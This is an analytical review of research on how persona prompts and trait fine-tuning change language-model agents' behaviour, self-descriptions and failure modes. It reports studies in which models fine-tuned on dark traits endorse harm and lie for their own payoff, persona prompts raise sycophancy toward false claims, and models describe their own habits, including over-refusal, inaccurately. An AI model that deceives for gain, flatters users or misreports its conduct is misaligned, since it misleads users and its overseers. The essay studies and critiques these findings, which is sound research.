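The senior persona fits the view less well. A reader would probably have predicted that it would be patient. An older character might take the marshmallow now because it doesn't care much for a second one, but if the seniors had waited, their patience would have been even easier to explain. This is the same objection the LessWrong reader raised.

It is also debatable whether eating early was a failure. The rules listed both payoffs and allowed the agent to eat at any time, but included no instruction to aim for the larger payoff. An agent that eats a marshmallow while playing a character who craves them has arguably followed its prompt. Bogdanov and colleagues similarly say that the differences may reflect objectives that the prompt induced.

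### What the agents said when they gave in

Bogdanov and colleagues also collected the reasoning each agent wrote just before it ate. They developed seven categories from 100 examples, had a model sort the rest, and checked 200 of its labels by hand, with good agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect). Agents with child personas cited impulse or craving in 53.8% of cases and costs and benefits in 11.6%, while those with senior personas cited costs and benefits in 63.8% and impulse in 18.7%.

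The agents' explanations fit their personas better than their failure rates do. Both personas made failure much more likely, but agents given the child persona sounded like children, while those given the senior persona sounded like people weighing up an offer. Bogdanov and colleagues call these patterns "failure fingerprints". They are weak evidence about behaviour, because every agent in this part of the analysis took the same action, and the percentages describe only what the agents wrote beforehand.

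The study also found that agents' explanations can change while their behaviour doesn't. Agents that could see their peers ate about as often as isolated agents, but 5.0% of them cited what others were doing, which no isolated agent did. Isolated agents cited fatigue more often (13.4% against 7.7%). Fatigue also became a more common explanation as the run went on, reaching 19.7% in the last six minutes, although language models don't get tired from waiting. Bogdanov and colleagues think that the models have most likely learned how people talk about self-control, or that the task makes such talk natural after many steps. The results therefore support the learned-character account most clearly for what agents say.

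Pooling the eight models can also confuse a persona's effect on the explanations with differences between models. Of the 13,780 explanations that the researchers could classify, 4,545 came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and only 15 from GPT-4o-mini. Claude 3 Haiku cited costs and benefits in 71.9% of its failures, while GPT-OSS-20B cited impulse in 58.5%. If the senior persona caused failures mainly in models that often cite costs and benefits, part of the pattern of explanations attributed to it comes from those models. The odds ratios have a related weakness, because the regression allows each model its own failure rate but assumes that a persona multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor in every model.

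Individual runs were hard to predict despite these large average effects. GPT-4o-mini rarely failed, but in one run it played an adult with a neutral attitude and ate in the seventeenth minute. Qwen3-235B waited to the end in a run where it played a child who craved marshmallows, with other people present.

### Careless by personality or by instruction

The marshmallow study used ages and cravings, but derailers are personality traits. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (Fitz, Romero and colleagues, 2025) tested prompts for high, medium and low levels of each Big Five trait on GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and two sizes of Llama 3. Each prompt told the model to match its responses to a description. The low-conscientiousness description began "I'm extremely unsure, extremely messy, extremely irresponsible" and continued with seven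 more adjectives, ending in "extremely careless".

The models then took five sets of tests. MMLU measures general knowledge, and TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions. ETHICS tests five kinds of moral judgement, and WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems. A sycophancy test challenges the model's answers to see whether it changes them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without a persona and with a low-conscientiousness persona.

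| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | ETHICS, everyday morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 83.2 → 44.4 | 84.6 → 67.8 | 71.4 → 38.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.5 → 43.3 | 77.8 → 69.8 | 67.0 → 45.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.2 → 65.0 | 89.0 → 86.3 | 64.9 → 60.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.1 → 72.9 | 89.4 → 88.3 | 71.5 → 67.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.6 → 50.6 | 63.5 → 58.9 | 63.0 → 51.3 |

Fitz and colleagues call the effect catastrophic and write that three models lost 20–40 percentage points on safety tasks. Their results fully support this only for GPT-4.1, which lost between 26 and 39 points on TruthfulQA and on every part of ETHICS. Llama 3 70B lost that much on some tests and far less on others. The largest loss for Llama 4 Maverick was 12 points. The sycophancy results conflict between models. A lower "safety" score also doesn't always mean a loss of safety, because a model that gets fewer WMDP questions right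 has shown less dangerous knowledge.

GPT-4.1's collapse is not good evidence for the view, because a developer who tells a model to match the description "extremely careless" has asked for careless answers. On a multiple-choice test, the only obvious way to follow that instruction is to get questions wrong. A model that had learned what "careless" means, but nothing else about careless people, could produce the same scores. To support the view, the failure has to be one that the prompt didn't name.

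Two further results suggest that the models were following the prompt's wording more than a stable character. Fitz and colleagues gave each model a personality questionnaire after the prompt, and the low-conscientiousness prompt brought all five models' conscientiousness scores down to between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V3 scored almost as low as GPT-4.1, yet it lost 5 points on TruthfulQA while GPT-4.1 lost 39. When the prompt combined low conscientiousness with low agreeableness and high extraversion, GPT-4.1 still rated itself at 1.17 for conscientiousness, but it scored 83.7% on MMLU, close to normal, and 74.2% on TruthfulQA. If a careless character brings careless mistakes, making that character unpleasant and outgoing as well shouldn't remove most of them. The long list of other adjectives may have made carelessness a less prominent part of the instruction.

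The study's most consistent loss was in everyday morality. Prompting for low agreeableness lowered that score in all five models, by 20 to 32 points, while four of them lost less than 5 points on MMLU. But the adjectives for low agreeableness include "immoral" and "dishonest", so these prompts also described the failure being tested.

High extraversion is a much fairer test. Its prompt uses adjectives a developer might choose for a customer service agent, such as friendly, talkative, bold, energetic and cheerful, and none of them concerns accuracy. TruthfulQA scores fell in every model, by 3 to 9 points compared with no persona, and were 6 to 13 points lower than with a low-extraversion prompt of the same form but opposite adjectives. High openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness each changed the score by less than 3 points in any model, so adding a flattering description doesn't by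 itself explain the fall.

The view predicts this kind of result, in which an attractive trait brings an unmentioned weakness. Fitz and colleagues connect it to research in which extraverted people were more willing to deceive for social gain. But TruthfulQA doesn't measure deception, and a simpler explanation is that bold, talkative characters in the training text repeat popular beliefs more often. Neither explanation was predicted in advance. Fitz and colleagues varied the phrasing and tone of the conscientiousness prompts and the effect persisted (79.9% on TruthfulQA for high and 66.5% for low, averaged over the variants), but they didn't run this check for extraversion. The missing check matters because *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that, in small open models, patterns of persona effects can be predictable within one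 model and still carry over poorly to other models or to reworded prompts.

High conscientiousness, the trait closest to a derailer, had almost no effect. Describing it with adjectives such as orderly, self-disciplined and thorough moved TruthfulQA scores by about 2 points at most and MMLU scores by less. The study gives no sign that thoroughness brings a weakness with it, but it could hardly have found one, because a model answering one multiple-choice question at a time has no deadlines to miss or colleagues' work to recheck.

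### Training a model on dark traits

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, changed the models themselves instead of using prompts that name the failure. They took published questionnaires for the three Dark Triad traits and answered every item as the most extreme scorer would. They then fine-tuned seven models on these answers, continuing their training on small sets of 36 to about 140 examples. Each example was a questionnaire statement followed by "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". For comparison, they also trained "light" models on the opposite answers, for a total of 56 fine-tuned models.

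The researchers tested the models on tasks that weren't in the training data. In one set of moral dilemmas, the harmful act is wrong both by its consequences and by ordinary moral rules. The original models endorsed it in 22.3% of cases, and models trained on all three dark traits did so in 44.3%. In another task, the model could send a false message that increased its own payoff at the receiver's expense. The original models lied in an average of 1.03 of three trials, and the dark models lied in 1.44. Training on the opposite answers lowered the dark-trait scores, so the effect came from the content of the answers rather than from questionnaire training itself.

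The spread from questionnaire answers to moral choices fits the idea that models store antisocial traits as a bundle. But Machiavellianism questionnaires are about manipulating people, so a model trained to endorse their statements doesn't have to generalise very far to lie for a higher payoff. The model also lied only by choosing an option in a short scenario. Lulla and colleagues report that the trained models had overfitted to short answers and become generally poor at following instructions, so nobody could have used them as agents.

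The results are also less specific than derailer research would require. All the dark models scored highest on Machiavellianism, including those trained on narcissism or psychopathy. Psychopathy scores rose the most relative to the original models, whatever the training set. A developer could have predicted from the training set that a model would behave worse, but not which dark trait would dominate.

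Behaviour differed somewhat between the sets. Models trained on Machiavellianism endorsed the most harm in the dilemmas (54.0%), and those trained on narcissism told the most lies (1.62 out of three). Lulla and colleagues say the narcissism result matches their study of 318 people, in which lying helped to predict narcissism. But the statistical model behind that finding predicted narcissism in new participants slightly worse than guessing the average would have (a cross-validated R² of −0.09), so the human study is weak support for the comparison.

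### Why training doesn't settle what a prompt does

Lulla and colleagues didn't test the original models with a dark persona prompt. Whether their result carries over to prompts depends on how similar prompting is to training. Marks and colleagues give one reason to expect some similarity. The persona vectors that shift when developers train a model on a trait also shift when a prompt describes that trait. If the bundle is stored in the model, both methods may draw on it.

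They also describe an experiment with the opposite result. When researchers trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the user's request to ask for insecure code explicitly, the model did not become broadly malicious. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who learns to act by playing a bully in a school play, whereas a child who is praised for real bullying learns to bully. A helpful assistant writes insecure code when asked, so doing so is weak evidence about its character.

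A persona prompt is also a request, so a model told "you are a ruthless negotiator" can plausibly continue in two ways. It can write as a ruthless person would, with whatever else such people tend to do, or as a helpful assistant who is playing one and leaves out the parts the user wouldn't want. Fine-tuning on unexplained answers makes the second less plausible, because nobody in the training examples has asked for a performance. The experiment on requested code measured the model's behavior afterwards, in unrelated conversations, so it doesn't show which of the two a model produces while the prompt is in place.

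On questionnaires, prompts are no weaker than fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning changes the Assistant itself, while a prompt leaves the trained Assistant in place and has to counteract it at every step. Fitz and colleagues' low-agreeableness prompt raised GPT-4.1's Machiavellianism score from 2.56 to the maximum of 5, whereas the models that Lulla and colleagues trained on Machiavellianism averaged 4.22 on the same questionnaire. That prompt explicitly called the character immoral and dishonest, so the comparison shows only how strongly a prompt can produce the traits it names. A developer who asks for a thorough analyst or a bold negotiator would need to know how much the prompt adds beyond those traits.

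## The view that the task decides and the persona mostly changes the talk

The second view is that the task determines what an agent does, and a persona mostly changes how the model describes itself and words its replies. A model told that it is agreeable can call itself agreeable by paraphrasing its prompt. To choose an action, it must also consider a goal, a set of options and a situation, and most of the text describing these has nothing to do with personality. This could explain why, in Fitz and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3 rated itself almost as careless as GPT-4.1 did but lost far less accuracy.

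If this view is right, a developer who wants to know how an agent will fail should study the task rather than the persona, and can learn little by asking the agent about itself.

### Questionnaire scores and behaviour

*The Personality Illusion* tested 12 models, six small and six much larger, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B. Each model filled in two questionnaires designed for people, one on the Big Five personality traits and one on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. The models also did tasks adapted from psychology experiments, which measured their behaviour in five ways.

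| Measure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Chooses how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. Good cards earn points, and a bad card loses points and ends the game |
| Stereotyping | Assigns words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two social groups |
| Overconfidence | Answers factual questions and rates its confidence in each answer |
| Inconsistency | Sees its own answer again and gives a second confidence rating |
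| Sycophancy | Answers a moral dilemma, then answers again after a user argues for the opposite choice |

Research on people suggests a direction for most pairs of trait and behaviour. Agreeable people, for example, tend to be more sycophantic and to take fewer risks. About 24% of the links between the models' traits and their behaviour were statistically significant, well above the 5% normally expected by chance. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the direction suggested by the human research, about what chance would produce. A developer who knew a model's agreeableness score could not have used that research to predict whether the model would be more or less sycophantic.

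This was a hard test for the questionnaires, because the researchers looked for links between trait scores and behaviour within each model. They varied only the temperature, the random seed and a bland system prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant", which should not change a model's trait scores much between runs. Most personality research compares different people, but this test is more like checking whether small changes in one person's answers predict that person's behaviour.

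The largest models matched the human directions more often. Counting all links, significant or not, Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched 64% of the time, GPT-4o 68% and Qwen3-235B 82%. Only Qwen's result was clearly better than chance, and one such result among 12 models is weak evidence that the gap closes as models grow.

### What an agreeable persona changed

The researchers then gave the models personas, using three prompt formats from earlier studies. To measure the effect, they fitted a regression that works backwards, predicting from a model's score whether it had a persona:

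log[P(persona) / (1 − P(persona))] = α + β × score + controls

The more a persona changes a score, the better the score predicts the persona, and the larger β is. For self-reported agreeableness, β was 3.95, so a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that the model had the agreeable persona by about 52. For sycophancy, β was 0.03 (p = 0.67), which multiplies the odds by only 1.03. Similarly, a persona high in self-regulation raised self-reported self-regulation, but the number of cards a model turned over didn't predict whether it had the persona.

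The sycophancy result depended somewhat on the prompt format. The coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 across the three formats, and the highest value was significant. The regression also estimated a single coefficient for all 12 models, so if the persona made some models more sycophantic and others less, the effects would have partly cancelled out.

The choice of tasks also made an effect less likely. The researchers picked sycophancy and risk-taking because the links expected from human research had been weak or absent for those behaviours. The card game prompt also included an instruction to maximise points, which left little for a persona to change. In Bogdanov and colleagues' marshmallow test, where personas had large effects, the prompt included no such goal.

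### Whether better questions close the gap

The Big Five may be the wrong instrument. In a follow-up, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, the same team (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceeds .20 in people. They gave 11 models questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people's intentions predict what they do. The questions were about the task itself, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in this game.

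When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the answers predicted behaviour about as well as people's stated intentions do, with an average correlation of .40 across sycophancy, honesty and risk-taking. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing (a correlation of .07 at best).

But a model that can see its own answers may be sticking to them. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the correlation for sycophancy fell from .47 to −.07, while the one for honesty fell only from .67 to .53. The models' stated intentions about sycophancy were fairly stable between the two set-ups, but their behaviour changed. Asking a model whether it will stand up to a user seems to work partly as an instruction to do so, so we can't infer much from its answer about what it would have done if nobody had asked. The correlation for Qwen's 235B model,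 which had matched human patterns best in the earlier study, fell from .72 to −.14 across all tasks.

The team then tried 30 detailed character descriptions, to see whether a persona would give the models a more stable identity. The models' self-descriptions became more consistent between conversations, but the link between self-description and behaviour did not return in any of the nine models that had lost it. It weakened in the two that had kept it, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B. This supports the second view's claim about self-description. The personas may still have changed behaviour, because a persona can alter what a model does in ways that the model's stated intentions don't predict.

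Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested whether the gap comes from using questions written for people. Contreras gave 25 models a new questionnaire about habits specific to language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers, and had 151 people rate samples of the models' replies to ordinary requests. The average correlation between self-report and rating was .09. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but the raters found it slightly more guarded. The human ratings correlated at .51 with those of a panel of other language models, so they were not just noise. Contreras assigned no personas, so the result concerns models' default characters. It still gives developers reason not to rely on an agent's description of its own habits.

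### Personas that changed more than self-description

Other experiments found larger effects on behaviour. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, wrote 275 personas, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and gave them to 13 small open models. Each model rated how agreeable every character was, then played each one while users stated opinions and asked whether the character agreed. In nine models, the more agreeable characters agreed with users more often, and the correlation was highest in Llama 3.1 8B, at .87. In the largest model, GPT-OSS 20B, the more agreeable characters tended to agree less often, with a correlation of −.48.

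In the same nine models, the average persona also made the model less sycophantic than it was without one. Llama 3.1 8B scored .36 on a scale from 0 to 1 without a persona and averaged .05 with one, and over 99% of its personas scored below .36. Making the persona more agreeable raised sycophancy again. An experiment that compares only an agreeable persona with no persona, as *The Personality Illusion* did, might find no difference because the two effects offset each other. That study used much shorter prompts and a different test, so this is only a possible explanation for its null result.

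A defender of the second view could reply that agreeing with an opinion is still talk, but that reply works less well for *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (Han, Kwon and Gratch, 2026), in which agents negotiated a refund. Agreeable buyers gave up more than 40% of the refund by the final turns, while disagreeable ones mostly gave up less than 10%. But the prompt for low agreeableness included "argumentative" and "hostile", which comes close to telling the agent not to concede. Every agreement rate the paper reports is also a multiple of 10%, which suggests only about ten dialogues per condition. In a second task, where agents had to agree on a ranking, agreeable agents did so in 90% of dialogues and disagreeable ones in 70%, a difference of perhaps two dialogues.

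Talk can't always be separated from action, because many agents produce text as their work. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, one task asked for a brief hospital guideline on heart failure, with and without a cardiologist persona, under the same formal constraints, such as using no commas. A program checked compliance, which personas lowered by 17 to 30 percentage points in all eight models. If another program has to read the agent's output, breaking a format rule means failing the task, even though only the wording has changed. The study did not control for the text a persona adds to the prompt, so the drop may have nothing to do with the role itself.

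Whether a change in wording affects the result may depend on the task. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) found that personality prompts changed how agents communicated in every model it tested, but changed objective outcomes only under some task structures.

### One investigation told as three stories

The studies so far measure the effect of a persona. To find out whether the task has a larger effect, researchers have to vary both. Wang and colleagues built three text games with the same rules but different stories. In the first, a student investigates a disease outbreak on a tropical island. In the second, an engineer traces a fault in a company's computer system. In the third, a detective solves a diamond theft in a Victorian mansion.

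Each game has four stages, in which the agent works out the general type of problem, the specific problem, its source and the solution. In the mansion, these are the type of crime, the culprit, the location and the method. At each turn the agent can read a document, talk to a character, run a test or move to another location. It can use each source only once per stage and has a limited number of turns. Between stages, the game clears the agent's memory except for its last answer.

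The ten personas were descriptions of about 80 words based on theories of learning styles. One was "methodical and thorough", another preferred to learn through conversation, and a third liked to look at the big picture. The researchers ran 1,890 sessions across three models, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B.

The story strongly affected what the agents did. The table gives the average share of GPT-4o's actions in each game, and moves make up the rest.

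| Action | Disease | Computer fault | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 24% | 58% | 39% |
| Talk | 29% | 6% | 18% |
| Test | 6% | 7% | 19% |

The other two models showed the same pattern, talking most in the disease game, reading most in the computer fault game and testing most in the theft game. Wang and colleagues attribute this to training text, in which doctors consult people, engineers read documentation and detectives examine evidence. To test this idea, they predicted that a fourth game, set in a restaurant kitchen, would bring more talking than the average of the first three, and it did (21% against 18%). The story's effect persisted when they replaced the action names with meaningless codes. Talking in the disease game rose from 31% to 52%, although this check used only 21 sessions.

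These habits didn't reliably help. In the computer game, agents that read more succeeded more often. In the disease game, GPT-4o agents that talked more succeeded less often (a correlation of −.29), though the correlation was slightly positive for Llama agents. So an agent with any persona could fail in a way typical of the story.

### How much the story explained

To compare the story with the persona, Wang and colleagues used an analysis of variance. It splits the total variation in a measure, such as the share of reading, into parts:

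total = story + persona + interaction + remainder

Each part divided by the total gives η² (eta squared), the proportion of the variation that a factor explains. For reading, talking and testing, the story's η² was 5 to 31 times the persona's. On Llama, the persona explained slightly more of the variation in moving between locations than the story did (.25 against .21).

The ratio depends on which stories and personas the researchers chose, and more extreme personas would have explained more. It also counts only a persona's average effect across the three games. Suppose a persona raises the share of talking by 10 percentage points in the disease game, lowers it by 10 in the theft game and doesn't change it in the computer game. Its average effect is zero, so all of its influence is counted in the interaction. The ratio of 5 to 31 therefore shows that the personas had little consistent effect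 on these actions across the games, but they could still have had large effects in each one.

The personas did have large effects within individual games. In the computer game, they explained up to 64% of the variation in a measure of behaviour. In the disease game on Llama, success rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona. Differences that large matter to a developer whose agent does only one kind of work, but the developer would need to measure them on that work, because the effects in these games may not carry over.

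Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on 16 measures of behaviour in one game and tested it on another. It identified the right persona 10.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. Some persona differences may still have carried over between games. In four of the six pairings, the classifier labelled between 71% and 97% of all sessions as the conversational persona, probably because the new story changed behaviour in ways that resembled that persona. A classifier that first subtracted each game's average might have done better.

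Their consistency index makes this correction. For each persona and each game, it takes the average of every measure and expresses it as a z-score, the distance from the average of all ten personas in that game in standard deviations. This gives a profile of 16 numbers per game. The index is the average correlation between a persona's three profiles:

consistency = [r(disease, computer) + r(disease, theft) + r(computer, theft)] / 3

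A value of 1 would mean that a persona differs from the others in the same way in every game, and a value near 0 would mean that its differences in one game don't predict those in another. When the researchers shuffled the persona labels at random, 5% of the values exceeded .33. At least five personas exceeded .33 on Llama, where the conversational one reached .80, but only one did on GPT-OSS-120B and none did on GPT-4o. The "methodical and thorough" persona scored .57 on Llama and .12 on GPT-4o. So on Llama, some personas did differ from the others in similar ways across games, which the classifier's overall figure doesn't show.

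### Words that name an action

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between personas to behavioural anchors, which are phrases that map directly onto an action the agent can take. "Prefers learning through conversation" maps onto the talk action in any of the games. The big-picture persona's "high-level thinking" doesn't map onto any of the four actions, and that persona had the lowest average consistency of the ten.

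Their statistical support for this is partly circular. They counted an anchor whenever one of a persona's 16 measures differed from the average in the same direction in all three games, and the number of anchors explained 65% of the variation in the consistency index. But the index also measures whether those differences are the same in all three games, so the two were bound to be related. When the researchers instead counted action words in the persona descriptions, the count didn't significantly predict how recognisable a persona was in a new game. The persona told to examine every resource had four action words but ranked ninth in consistency, because those words applied to every kind of action.

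An experiment on GPT-4o gives better evidence. The researchers rewrote the conversational persona without its action words, so that "conversation and discussion" became "collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making". The persona's consistency fell from .22 to .01, but this is limited evidence because .22 was already below .33, a level that random labels sometimes exceed. The change in how much the agents talked is more convincing. With the original wording, they talked more than the average persona in every game, by 0.31, 0.88 and 0.72 standard deviations. With the rewrite, those differences fell to 0.12, 0.34 and 0.15.

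The rewrite is also much harder to understand than the original, so the effect may be due to jargon rather than the missing action words. A plain but abstract version, such as "values other people's views", would have helped separate the two explanations. The researchers repeated the experiment with the persona that examines every resource and report that its consistency fell from 0.86 to 0.37. However, their table of GPT-4o results gives that persona a consistency of 0.00 before any rewriting, and they don't explain the difference.

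The idea of anchors fits some other results. Shah and colleagues' confrontational critic personas included a description of how the critics communicate, which is close to telling a model to disagree. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, personas written as intentions about risk changed one model's choices in the expected order.

The difference matters to a developer choosing between the instructions "be careful" and "read each document before acting". An agent told to be careful might read another log in the computer game and check another alibi in the theft, or it might only sound more cautious in its reports. If the agent is told to read each document before acting, the developer can guess how it might go wrong, for instance by using up its turns on a long list of documents, and can check its log to see whether it did.

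Even an explicit instruction doesn't remove the influence of the story. Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o agents to devote at least 60% of their actions to reading, talking or testing. The share of the required action rose in eight of nine combinations of instruction and game, but how far the agents complied still varied with the story. In the theft story, the instruction to test had no effect. The researchers suggest that the detective story had already pushed testing as high as it could go, but GPT-4o agents there normally spent only 19% of their actions on tests, far below the required 60%. A limited supply of tests could also explain the result.

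An instruction to take a specific action can call for the wrong one. In the disease game, GPT-4o agents that talked more tended to do worse, so a persona that reliably makes an agent consult people could make failures more frequent as well as easier to predict.

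## The view that persona effects are real but differ from model to model

In Wang and colleagues' disease game, talking more was associated with lower success for GPT-4o agents but not for Llama agents. A persona that makes agents talk more could therefore harm one model but not another. According to the third view, such differences are normal, and although a persona can change how an agent fails, nobody can predict the change from the persona's wording without testing the particular model.

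This claim has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, a persona's effect on one model gives no information about its effect on another, so a developer who switches models has to start again. In the weak version, most models respond in a similar way, but a developer can find the exceptions only by testing. Different results from two models don't establish either version, since noise can also produce a difference.

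### Seven prompts on two models

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Floor*, argue for the strong version of this view. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they believed had strong alignment training (training that steers a model towards the conduct its developer wants), and Amazon's Nova Lite, which they believed had lighter training. They ran each model without a persona, with a persona for each Big Five trait, and with a "Skeptic" persona. The tasks were arithmetic, finding bugs in code, generating ideas, critical analysis, and responding to a user who confidently states something false. The table shows how often the models agreed with the false statements.

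| Persona | Nova Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 50% | 15% |
| Neuroticism | 45% | 20% |
| Openness | 45% | 15% |
| Conscientiousness | 40% | 15% |
| Agreeableness | 35% | 15% |
| No persona | 30% | 15% |
| Skeptic | 5% | 15% |

Zhang and colleagues were surprised that extraversion raised Nova's sycophancy more than agreeableness did. The extraversion prompt described somebody "bold, assertive, and decisive", and a reader might expect such a character to contradict a user who is wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that any persona that encourages enthusiasm or engagement weakens resistance to false claims. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2025), in *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits*, similarly propose that sycophancy may come from a combination of traits, such as high extraversion with low conscientiousness. Zhang and colleagues' extraversion prompt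 arguably described low conscientiousness too, since it said that the character preferred action to deliberation.

To compare models, Zhang and colleagues take the difference between the highest and lowest sycophancy rates across all the personas:

Δ(model) = max S(model, persona) − min S(model, persona)

Here S is the sycophancy rate. Δ is 5 percentage points for Claude and 45 for Nova. The paper proposes that developers treat a model as safe to customise if Δ is below 10 percentage points.

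### What 20 answers can establish

Each percentage in the table comes from 20 answers, so one answer changes it by 5 percentage points. Claude's highest and lowest percentages differ by one answer, and the effect of agreeableness on Nova is also one answer. Extraversion is ahead of agreeableness by three answers.

Zhang and colleagues report p-values of 0.17 for the effect of extraversion on Nova and 0.046 for the effect of the Skeptic persona. Both appear to be from one-sided tests, that is, tests for a difference in the expected direction only. The two-sided values are 0.33 and 0.09, so neither effect is significant at the usual 0.05 level.

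They acknowledge that the individual comparisons are weak and rely on the overall pattern that all five trait personas raised Nova's sycophancy. They put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, which assumes that the five comparisons are independent. But all five use the same control group, so if its score happened to be low, every persona would appear to raise sycophancy. If the personas had no effect, each of the six conditions would be equally likely to have the lowest score, so the control would have it about one time in six, or 12% of the time if we exclude ties.

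The evidence for the ranking of the traits is even weaker. A chi-squared test on Nova's results for the control and the five traits gives a p-value of about 0.8, so they differ no more than we would expect by chance. The surprising result for extraversion may therefore be noise.

The Skeptic result has stronger support. With that persona, Nova agreed with one false claim out of 20, compared with 43 out of 100 for the five trait personas together, a gap that would rarely arise by chance (p ≈ 0.001). However, the Skeptic prompt told the model not to accept claims at face value, which is the behavior the test measured. A developer could have predicted this effect from the wording, so the result is evidence against the view that wording is uninformative.

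Even the contrast between the two models is uncertain. On average, the trait personas raised sycophancy by 13 points on Nova and 1 point on Claude. If all the answers were independent, the standard error of that 12-point difference would be about 14 points. But the answers may not have been independent, because each task had 20 items and the same false claims probably appeared in every condition. Claude's seven scores are much closer together than independent samples would be, which suggests that the same few claims misled it each time. This is some evidence that the personas had little or no effect on Claude's answers. A claim-by-claim comparison could confirm this, but Zhang and colleagues report only totals.

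The proposed safety limit has a related problem, because noise makes Δ larger. If Nova had given independent answers with the same 36% chance of sycophancy in all seven conditions, Δ would still have averaged nearly 30 points. A model unaffected by personas could therefore easily fail the test.

Zhang and colleagues also compared persona effects across all five tasks and found almost no correlation between the models (0.006). They conclude that developers must test every model separately. But both models solved all the arithmetic problems, so personas made no difference there, and Claude's sycophancy hardly varied. The other effects were measured on small samples, and the resulting noise pulls a correlation towards zero even when two models respond alike.

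A revised version of *The Alignment Floor* claims less. Its abstract describes the work as a case study and reports only that at least one strongly aligned model had a small Δ and at least one lightly aligned model had a large one. The two models come from different companies and differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that alignment training caused the difference in Δ.

### Demographic personas in agents

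Cao and colleagues tested agents on longer tasks. They used 23 personas (three genders, six races or origins, six religions and eight professions) and five benchmarks, which covered household tasks, online shopping, a card game, operating a computer and querying a database. Scores fell the most in the card game. The table gives the scores for race and origin.

| Persona | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-235B |
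|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 71.2 | 61.7 |
| Black | 70.9 | 65.6 | 45.8 |
| White | 66.7 | 77.0 | 37.9 |
| Asian | 67.0 | 47.8 | 57.9 |
| From Africa | 70.6 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| From Europe | 70.1 | 58.7 | 52.0 |
| From America | 59.1 | 59.4 | 49.6 |

The worst racial persona was different for each model, and the White persona was the best for DeepSeek but the worst for Qwen. Effects in the other categories also varied by model. A Christian persona cut DeepSeek's card game score to 48.5 but slightly improved GPT-4o-mini's. In the household tasks, GPT-4o-mini did worst as a laborer, DeepSeek improved as a doctor, and Qwen did best as a student and got worse as a developer.

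Cao and colleagues attribute these shifts to stereotypes that the models learned in training. This fits some results, such as GPT-4o-mini's success rate on household tasks, which fell to 88% of its usual level with a male persona and rose to 108% with a female one. But the model did best with a non-binary persona (112%), and no familiar stereotype explains why a White persona lowered Qwen's card-game score by 24 points. A developer predicting the results from stereotypes would often have been wrong.

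Part of the loss may come from the short opening exchange in which Cao and colleagues assigned each persona, rather than from the personas themselves. The baseline had no such exchange. In the card game, the six personas in the table scored on average 11 points below the baseline on GPT-4o-mini, 12 on DeepSeek and 14 on Qwen. The exchange could explain why the loss was so similar across the three models. A baseline with a neutral exchange, such as "From now on, you are an assistant", would have tested this.

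Comparing the personas with one another avoids this problem, since they all shared the exchange. The gap between the best and worst personas was 32 points on DeepSeek, 20 on Qwen and 12 on GPT-4o-mini. Cao and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so it is hard to say how much of this would recur in a repeat experiment. Their household scores are all even percentages, which suggests 50 tasks, so a 4-point shift there would be only two tasks. The published figures also contain a mistake, as the stated losses for Qwen's Asian and European personas are 10 points larger than the scores imply.

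The kind of task mattered too. When agents operated a computer or queried a database, most personas stayed within 5 points of the baseline. Those tasks require a correct command, whereas the card game requires planning against an opponent. If the card game results are not mostly noise, a persona's effect depends on the combination of model and task, so a developer can't assume that a model stable on one kind of work will be stable on another.

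### Names and favourite colours

In Luz de Araujo and colleagues' experiment, a name or a favourite colour was enough to change accuracy, though these details have less obvious bearing on an agent's choices than a demographic label. How often this happened varied between models. Colours affected accuracy in about four times as many tasks on Llama 3.1 70B as on the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B, but across all nine models, size had no significant effect on this kind of sensitivity.

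The larger models were no less sensitive to irrelevant persona details by default, but size mattered more when the researchers tried to correct for this. They told models that irrelevant attributes shouldn't affect answer quality, had them answer without a persona and then revise in character, or did both. This reduced the harm from irrelevant details in the two largest models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-72B. In the smaller models it generally didn't help, and performance suffered on more tasks.

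Luz de Araujo and colleagues also have evidence against the strong version of the view, since they found that persona effects were generally consistent across models, particularly within a family. For example, expert personas improved performance on history questions or left it unchanged in every model, and harmed performance in physics and engineering or left it unchanged. So testing a persona on one model gives some information about another, especially if the same company made both. Zhou and colleagues found less consistency among small open models, so this may not hold for every pair.

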